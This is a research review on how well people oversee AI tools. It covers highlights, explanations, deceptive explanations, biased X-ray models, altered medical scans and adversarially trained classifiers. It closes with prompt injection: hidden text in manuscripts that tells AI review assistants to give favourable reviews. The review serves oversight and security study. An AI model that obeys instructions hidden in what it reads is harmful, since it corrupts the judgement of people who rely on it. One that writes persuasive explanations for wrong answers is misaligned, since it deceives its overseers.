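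If the two groups were about equal in size, a rough test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for the drop on wrong answers and about 0.4 for the gain on right ones. The scoring may have exaggerated both effects, because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

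Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still help overall, because language models are usually right. By the study's figures, the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. They estimate an average gain of about three percentage points across 17 sets of questions. That estimate treats all mistakes as equally costly, and they warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability in areas such as medicine and law. Nobody manipulated the answers or the highlights in this study, and the 75% threshold would not apply if someone could choose which wrong answers to send for review.

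### When highlights help readers catch errors

Some kinds of highlighting have helped people find mistakes. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked 354 people to check answers shown with a passage from Wikipedia. Some participants also saw handmade highlights linking phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that supposedly referred to the same thing. A bad link can expose a mistake, such as when the question is about a film and the highlight marks the novel it was based on. People caught about 50% of the wrong answers with these highlights and about 45% without them. They still accepted roughly 71% of all answers, although they had read that the system was wrong about half the time.

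Software can also highlight statements that may be false. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents using AI-written responses, many with planted errors. Accuracy was 78% without highlights, 84% when the software marked suspect sentences in one colour, and 87.5% when it used separate colours for statements that contradicted the documents and statements that the documents did not support.

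In a final round, the researchers reversed the labels on ten of 20 responses. Accuracy was 79% on those ten and 90% on the others. People had scored about 79% without highlights, so the reversed labels seem to have left them no less accurate than having no highlights at all. The participants knew that the highlights were imperfect, and they could open the original documents. But very few people took part, and they did this round last and with a new set of documents, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

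Marking doubtful text can also make people more trusting. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI-written answers to eight medical questions, four of which were answered wrongly. One group saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was when generating it. This group agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, but was not reliably more accurate. Perhaps they assumed the unshaded words were reliable. If so, the shading would be most dangerous when a model is confident and wrong, which Villavicencio and colleagues say is common.

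### Highlights that share a classifier's blind spots

The model that wrote the answers also produced the word shading. Such highlights can be very useful for finding a model's weaknesses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used them to find failures in a safety classifier, which was meant to block any sentence in which a story character got hurt. They paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would pass as safe. They then trained the classifier on these failures and had the contractors attack it again.

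To speed up the search, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Contractors could also click on a word to see replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Finding a failure in the original classifier took an average of 20 minutes without the tool and 13 with it. After the classifier's extra training, it took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The tool provided both highlights and suggested words, so these times do not show how much the highlights contributed.

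The tool estimated a word's influence by calculating how much the score would change if the classifier's representation of that word changed slightly. If the classifier misses an important word, the score will tend to change little, and the tool will probably leave the word unmarked. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character insists on being fine, and another answers, "Look at your hand!" and then "It's your only one!" A human reader understands that the character has lost a hand. If the classifier does not connect the last line with an injury, the tool is unlikely to highlight it.

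This did not matter much to the contractors, because they had written the injury themselves and only wanted to know what would change the score. An overseer who has to decide whether an unfamiliar passage is safe needs to find what the classifier missed. The same highlights could draw their attention away from it and lead them to repeat the classifier's error.

Even for finding failures, the tool still relied on human ingenuity. When Ziegler and colleagues used it themselves, they found more blatant failures than their contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. The contractors' times are therefore a poor measure of how easily a more skilled attacker could get past the classifier.

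Using separate software to choose the highlights avoids some of these blind spots, but the answer under review can still influence what the software selects. In the study by Irons and colleagues, a simple word-matching program chose the three paragraphs by searching for words from the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could lead it to paragraphs that seemed to support that answer. People still did about as well with those paragraphs as with the full article, although the researchers suggest the full article may be safer for complex answers.

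## Explanations written to win trust for wrong answers

Some tools go beyond highlighting and explain their answers. A loan officer might read that the software recommends rejecting an application because the applicant has missed four payments. Seeing the reason is meant to help people tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A useful explanation should therefore raise *p*, the rate at which people adopt right answers, and lower *q*, the rate at which they adopt wrong ones.

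Several studies found that people did better when an AI system explained itself, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have helped. In one study, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the 87% they would have reached by accepting all of the AI's answers.

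For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers who had the AI's help all saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was a highlight on the supporting text for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

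On the beer reviews, workers scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task, but they made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, workers with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

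These effects can cancel out in the simple model from the first section. Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to adopt the tool's answer, right or wrong. With the beer-review figures (*U* = 0.82, *a* = 0.84), accuracy rises by 1.8 points where the tool is right and falls by 8.2 points where it is wrong. Overall accuracy rises by 0.2 points because the tool is right far more often. If an attacker could make the tool wrong on every review, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 8.2 points.

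The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, highlights supporting its answer raised workers' accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and workers learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers therefore came to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried showing workers the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. Workers then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the AI's answer may not be enough if people still have to find the right one. Workers still liked these explanations when a person had prepared them. On the logic questions, 63% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

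For the logic questions in this experiment, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in a similar style. Nobody was trying to deceive the workers, but an attacker would argue for wrong answers in much the same way.

### Biased models and X-ray heatmaps

Regulators have also hoped that explanations would expose faulty AI. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their models' logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such review works. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung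 disease was a cause in each case.

Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy, and the next six with it, The Hospitalist reported. Three of those six used a standard model, and the other three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

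The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map had a good reason to reject the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
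|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help clinicians recognise a biased model. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm or made up for more than half of the loss.

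*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, found a hint of a benefit from explanations. When the software was wrong, clinicians' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they also saw which parts of the face it had used, compared with 0.056 if they saw only its answer. The uncertainty around both figures was large.

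### An explanation that hid the use of race

The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment at least pointed towards the models' real flaw. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations that concealed a model's flaw, using the example of bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. Race and gender were clearly the facts the students most wanted to exclude, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates were the ones they most wanted to include.

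The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They also prepared three explanations of it, each a short list of if-then rules. A standard test of such an explanation is its fidelity, the share of cases in which its rules give the same result as the model:

fidelity = 1 − probability that the explanation and the model disagree

All three explanations had a fidelity of 97% to 99%, but they differed in which facts they mentioned. Each of 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

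| What students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the first two groups and the last two is very large. The students' comments also show that race and gender were the main reason for their decisions.

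An explanation can have high fidelity and still be misleading because different traits are often correlated. Suppose a model rejects everyone in a certain ethnic group, and everyone in that group, and nobody else, lives in one district. An explanation that says the model rejects everyone from that district would match all of its decisions, so its fidelity would be 100%, even though the model doesn't use location. An overseer who tested the explanation against those decisions would find nothing wrong.

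The effect appeared even though the students had read that the explanations showed only correlations, not what caused the model's decisions. Perhaps they judged an explanation mainly by whether it matched their idea of a fair decision. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* also found explanations most helpful when they fitted their own thinking, and large mismatches could make them sceptical. Such scepticism is useful when an accurate explanation reveals a bad model, but it offers little protection against someone who knows what the overseer expects to see.

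Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants explore several explanations of the model, using software that could answer questions such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that it matters who chooses the explanation. An attacker who also controlled the software could still give misleading answers.

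### Trust in wrong answers

The bail students made one decision about a whole model, whereas *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) looked at trust in individual answers, using explanations written by a language model. The paper considers an attacker who changes the wording of an AI's explanation but not its answer. The researchers recruited 205 people from a US university and an online work platform, and showed each of them 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten of the answers were right and had sound explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations designed to sound convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

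Fan and colleagues summarise the results with a measure they call the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust with misleading explanations − average trust with sound explanations

Suppose people give wrong answers with misleading explanations an average rating of 3, and right answers with sound explanations an average of 6. The gap is 3 minus 6, or −3, so they can tell the two apart fairly well. If both average 4.5, the gap is zero, and the ratings don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A positive gap means people trust the wrong answers more. A good overseer should have a strongly negative gap, so even a gap of zero is a bad result.

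| Ratings included | Misleading explanation, wrong answer | Sound explanation, right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant relied mainly on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Participant relied mainly on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | About 4.53 | About +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
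| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

The study's headline finding, that people trusted misleading and sound explanations almost equally, holds for the roughly 65% of ratings in which participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the answer was right and the explanation sound, so people could to some extent tell sound explanations from misleading ones, mostly when they knew something about the subject.

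The differences between questions are larger. Participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they doubt they can check it.

They also propose that explanations are more dangerous in fact-driven subjects such as medicine than in subjects such as mathematics, where people can scrutinise the reasoning. This doesn't explain why participants did well on history, which also depends on facts. Participants may have known more history than medicine.

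The gap also varied with education. It was −0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's, but only −0.19 for people without a degree. It was also close to zero for 18- to 24-year-olds, at −0.14. These last two groups probably overlap, since part of the sample came from a university and many participants without degrees may have been students. The study therefore cannot show whether education or age mattered more.

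Fan and colleagues also count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. These participants gave high ratings in general, but their gap was −1.17, among the most negative in the study, which means that by the study's own measure they told right answers from wrong ones comparatively well.

### What the trust ratings leave open

Participants rated their trust in the AI's answer but did not have to accept or reject it or give one of their own, so the study provides no data on their accuracy with or without the AI. The average rating of 4.5, just above the middle of the scale, could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the participants were convinced and half were not. These two cases would lead to very different numbers of errors.

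People who had just given several low ratings in a row trusted the next answer less. After one rating of 3 or below, average trust in the next answer was 4.1, and after ten in a row it was about 2. Fan and colleagues treat these low ratings as detected attacks and conclude that repeated detection erodes trust. But part of the pattern must come from differences between people. Someone who rates everything low will have long runs of "detections" and will also rate the next answer low, whether or not they have noticed anything wrong.

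Average trust across the whole session fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5, even though three-quarters of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants also rated their trust in AI in general before and after the session, and 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" while 10.9% moved the other way. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were similarly slow to lose trust in a tool that had stopped working.

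It is also unclear how much the misleading explanations contributed. The wrong answers always came with a persuasive explanation and the right ones with a sound explanation. No group saw wrong answers without an explanation, so there is no way to tell whether people would have trusted the answers just as much on their own.

### False reasons for believing false headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, did make that comparison. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

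Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanation increased the wrong label's effect by over 40%, but the label alone accounted for most of the combined effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty or emotional content may be responsible. A simpler reason may be that deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings, if people's first ratings were better than chance. For example, someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

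Some of the false explanations were logically invalid, meaning the AI's label would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. Suppose a headline reports that a city has banned bicycles. The explanation "True, because many cities regulate traffic" is invalid, since a city can regulate traffic without banning bicycles. "True, because the council voted last week to ban them" is valid, even if no such vote took place.

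People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. False explanations had raised belief by about that much on average, so the invalid ones seem to have lost most of their effect. But for true headlines, invalid explanations were at least as effective as valid ones at making people doubt the headline. Belief was 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

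Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This might help with some false headlines, but it would not expose the invented council vote, because the error there is factual rather than logical. People who scored better on a test of reflective thinking also did not resist the deceptive explanations significantly better.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, people can feel knowledgeable without knowing the answer, and Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants were overconfident.

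### When explanations make checking cheap

A common reply to such results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Researchers have tested this by varying how much work checking takes. Some of the evidence above fits this view. Participants were best at distrusting wrong answers on Fan and colleagues' easy questions, and highlights did no harm on the book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes. In Lamm and colleagues' study, links between a question and a passage helped people catch slightly more wrong answers, perhaps because readers only had to compare two phrases.

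The reply is most convincing when the overseer has the evidence at hand and can settle the answer with a short check, as with a calculation that shows every step or a claim about a contract with the relevant clause quoted beside it. It is weaker for the law school questions, where judging whether an argument is good takes much the same work as answering the question. It hardly applies to the headlines, because a false explanation adds new claims that the reader would have to research.

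The biased X-ray models are a harder case. A clinician can see in seconds that a heatmap covers bone instead of lung, but this shows only that the model's reason was bad. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the clinician has to make the diagnosis.

People also may not use an explanation to check the AI's answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating from scans how far along a pregnancy was averaged 17.2 seconds per image when shown the AI's estimate and 19.6 seconds when also shown an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ziadeh and Knoche found that experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, since they can often judge from the raw data.

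Even a quick check covers only what the explanation includes, as in Nguyen and colleagues' football example. An attacker could leave out the decisive fact or choose questions that the overseer cannot check quickly. The explanations in these experiments were also fixed texts, whereas an adviser in a dialogue can respond to the overseer's doubts.

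## Radiologists and software shown altered scans

In most of the experiments so far, only the tool's output was wrong, and the overseer could have found the truth in the heart sound, X-ray or text. If someone alters the scan itself, the radiologist and the software read the same false evidence.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how radiologists and screening software read altered CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) of lungs. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, spent about ten minutes on each of 80 scans. The researchers had added signs of cancer to 30 scans, removed them from another 30, and left 20 untouched, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the experiment. The researchers also ran the scans through a screening program that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

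The radiologists were right in 59 of their 60 judgments of untouched scans, and the program was right on all 20. The altered scans misled both the radiologists and the program nearly every time. The researchers then told the radiologists about the alterations and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered, to see whether they could tell where cancers had been added or removed.

| Alteration | Radiologists misled before the warning | Radiologists misled after the warning | Program misled |
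|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% | 100% |
| Cancer removed | 90–94% | 87% | 87–100% |

The ranges reflect an inconsistency in the paper. The text gives 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the program, but the patient-by-patient results show 81 of 90 judgments and 26 of 30 scans. (The paper also gives 70% and 90% for the warned radiologists, which seem to be averages that include the program.)

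The warning helped the radiologists detect added cancers, partly because one of them noticed a pattern that helped identify several, but it did almost nothing to help them detect removed ones. They identified only two of the 30 removals they judged, and wrongly reported a removal at five of 23 places where nothing had been removed. This makes sense, since someone who suspects a fake tumour can examine it closely, but a removed tumour leaves nothing obvious to examine.

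These percentages come from very few judgments. With three radiologists and five scans of each kind, 60% is nine out of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to over four-fifths. The warning was also stronger than a hospital could give, because half the scans had been altered.

Without any tool, the radiologists were right on about 1% of the scans with added cancers, compared with 98% of untouched scans. That drop is more informative than the usual comparison between aided and unaided accuracy. A program that was also wrong could hardly have lowered their 1% accuracy, so the usual comparison would make its errors seem almost harmless. The radiologists never saw the program's answers, so the experiment does not show whether its agreement would have made them more confident.

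### Why a second opinion did not help

The radiologists and the program agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mirsky and colleagues conclude that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, although three people with at most seven years of experience cannot represent the whole profession. In a hospital, this much agreement would look like confirmation of the diagnosis.

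A second opinion doesn't protect against shared errors like these. If a radiologist and a program each miss 100 of 1,000 cancers, only ten get past both when their errors are independent, but all 100 do when their errors coincide. A third checker with the same miss rate would cut the ten to one if its errors were also independent, but would leave the 100 unchanged if it missed the same cancers.

Now suppose that errors on genuine scans are independent, but an attacker removes the cancer from 50 of the 1,000 scans. Based on the patient-by-patient results above, these alterations would mislead the radiologist 90% of the time and the program 87%. Each one's overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to about 14%, but the number of cancers missed by both would rise from ten to about 50. A hospital that monitored the two separately would see a modest decline in each but not the roughly fivefold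 increase in cancers missed by both.

### Changes that people can and cannot see

Some attacks mislead only the software, making it give the wrong diagnosis through image changes too faint for people to notice. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that a radiologist may catch such an attack because the program's answer does not match what the image still shows. But the radiologist has to look carefully, and physicians often accepted a faulty tool's answers about unaltered sounds and scans.

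If an attack adds a convincing tumour to a scan or removes one, the radiologist can no longer catch the program's error by comparing its answer with the image, because the two match. Looking carefully only confirms the error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that replacing the whole image is riskier for the attacker, because the new image may conflict with the patient's history or earlier scans.

Zhou and colleagues tested the more convincing kind of attack on mammograms. Their diagnostic program correctly classified 363 of 438 original images, and altered versions misled it on 251 of those 363 (69%). Removing cancers worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319. Even on the original images, the program missed about 40% of the real cancers.

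Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, and could also answer "unsure". In one session, they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, without further explanation, before judging a new set of 440 images.

| Years of experience | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training | Overall accuracy, before and after training |
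|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 61%, 58% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 58%, 57% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 67%, 75% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 82%, 82% |
| Under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 53%, 46% |

Average overall accuracy was 64% both before and after training. Only the specialist with 12 years of experience clearly got better at telling altered images from real ones. The specialist with 13 years caught more altered images but also doubted more real ones, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious but not more skilled. Zhou and colleagues still think better training could help, and argue that false alarms matter less than missed attacks.

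The specialists judged only whether images were authentic and made no diagnoses. The study therefore cannot show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed, or whether they overlooked the same images that misled the program.

### Recent studies

Convincing fake scans have become much easier to make since these experiments. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that general-purpose image editors can now add or remove signs of disease in real scans when given written instructions.

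Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half real and half AI-generated, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing that some were fake. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that only seven of the 17 mentioned AI-generated images when asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. Once they knew that some images were fake, they told real from fake with average accuracies of 75% on one set of images and 70% on another. Years of experience made no difference. Four general-purpose AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the first set, and even the model that had made the fakes did not detect them all.

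JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. For a fake, an accurate diagnosis meant identifying the disease the image was supposed to show. They could not use their medical skill to tell whether an image came from a patient.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found lower detection rates with newer image generators. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, caught 45% of the synthetic X-rays and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but 34% of those based on a real X-ray of a healthy person. The second kind is closer to an altered scan, so tests that use wholly invented images may overstate how easy an actual attack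 would be to detect.

Even these detection rates would be of little use in a hospital where fakes are rare. Suppose one X-ray in 1,000 is fake. Out of 10,000 X-rays, a radiologist who performed as well as Wang and colleagues' readers would catch four or five of the ten fakes and wrongly flag about 760 real images. A radiologist who saw so few fakes would probably become less suspicious, and would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes.

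Results for other kinds of image vary widely. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists recognised about 19% of synthetic brain MRI images and flagged about 17% of real ones as synthetic, so they could barely tell the two apart. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that radiologists in another study recognised about three-quarters of synthetic images overall, but only 24% of their answers were right for the most convincing fake, a head CT.

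Expertise gave no more protection against altered images outside radiology. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 experienced researchers laboratory images, half of them altered to reverse the experiment's result. The researchers' average accuracy was 50.5%.

Specialised detection software can do better than people. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared their detector with one radiologist on ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images. The detector was right about 90% of the time and the radiologist 72%. It relies on small irregularities in texture and noise that have little medical meaning, so its errors may be less correlated with a radiologist's than a diagnostic program's errors are. But its accuracy was 87% on eye images from a generator not used in its training,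 and an attacker with access to the detector could keep changing a fake until it passed. Developers are still working on detecting fakes from unfamiliar generators. *HexMIL* (2026) describes a detector for altered CT scans that is trained on one generator's output and tested on output from others.

### Authenticating the scan

These results support the argument that hospitals should verify where a scan came from rather than expect radiologists to judge its authenticity by eye. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* makes the related point that expert perception in medicine depends on settings where inputs are normally authentic. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of images, and Mirsky and colleagues consider digital signatures the best way to detect tampering.

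A digital signature is a code that the scanner calculates from the image and a secret key. If someone later changes the image, the code no longer matches, and the viewing software can warn the radiologist. Unlike a second reader's judgement, this check does not depend on how the image looks, so a fake tumour realistic enough to mislead both the radiologist and the diagnostic program is no more likely to pass than a crude one.

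However, a signature protects an image only after it is signed. Someone who controls the scanner or has stolen its key can sign a false image. Old scans and scans that patients bring from elsewhere may have no signature, so a missing signature is suspicious only if nearly all genuine scans have one. The viewing software also has to check the signatures, and Mirsky and colleagues advise hospitals to confirm that it does.

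In 2019, the obstacle to signing scans was mostly adoption. The standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures, and some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital imaging network that used them. During a security test, they also intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network. The network's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". In 2026, RSNA's report on the X-ray study still listed signatures at the moment of capture and invisible watermarks as recommended safeguards.

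Without signatures, a radiologist needs unaltered evidence, such as an earlier scan, a blood test or a biopsy. A repeat scan might also expose the alteration, unless the attacker altered that scan too. But doctors order extra tests when something seems wrong, and only one of Mirsky and colleagues' unwarned radiologists reported anything odd, which was some noise near a single removed tumour.

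## Peer reviewers whose AI assistants read hidden instructions

Hidden text in a document can mislead an AI tool without changing what the human reader sees, whereas an altered scan misleads both the radiologist and the software. In July 2025, journalists reported that some scientific manuscripts contained text, invisible to people but readable by AI tools, that asked for a favourable review. The intended targets were peer reviewers, the researchers who score one another's papers and report on their strengths and weaknesses. At large AI conferences, several reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision.

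### Assistance without manipulation

When its input hasn't been manipulated, an AI assistant can improve reviews without changing verdicts much. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The assistant read the manuscript and the reviewer's report, but not the scores. It could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a passage that might already answer a question, or flag a rude remark. It added no criticisms of its own, and reviewers could ignore it.

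Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that the researchers selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because they were already well written. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.

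Scores changed by about the same amount on average with and without feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found similarly little effect at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some ICML 2026 reviewers could use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, while others had to work without them. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. They accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The real effect of AI use could be larger, because many reviewers ignored the ban and papers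 in the permissive group could also have reviewers who were not allowed to use AI. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates at ICLR 2024, where reviewers chose whether to use AI.

### The discovery and the response

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified an eighteenth. In ten of the 18, the instructions were to give a positive review; in three, to recommend acceptance; and in two, to do both. In the other three, the instructions were to praise particular strengths and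 mention particular trivial weaknesses. This last kind may be the hardest to notice, because a review with a few criticisms looks normal.

Lin found no hidden instructions on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But authors could add them for peer review and delete them before publication, so nobody knows how common the practice is.

One co-author, at KAIST in South Korea, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper, due to appear at ICML, would be withdrawn. Another, at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Lin objects that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, but these instructions consistently favoured the authors. Many were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another. Lin therefore calls the practice questionable research conduct and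 avoids assuming that every author meant to deceive.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* classes hidden instructions to AI reviewers as scientific misconduct, even though the 2025 conference banned reviewers from using AI to produce reviews. It compares hiding them in a paper to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it. The conference organisers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the ICML board but did not revoke the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away.

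ICLR's 2026 policy treats a favourable AI review obtained through hidden instructions as collusion and holds both author and reviewer responsible. The reviewer is answerable for whatever the tool wrote, even if they did not know about the hidden text.

Journals disagreed about whether reviewers should use AI. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed it for parts of the process. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited it, 32% permitted limited use and 22% gave no guidance.

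### How far hidden text shifts an AI's scores

The effect of hidden text depends heavily on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models reviewed 898 papers from three past conferences, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction to be favourable. The table shows the results for papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, which the researchers treat as the acceptance threshold. The ranges cover the three conferences.

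| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers that reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
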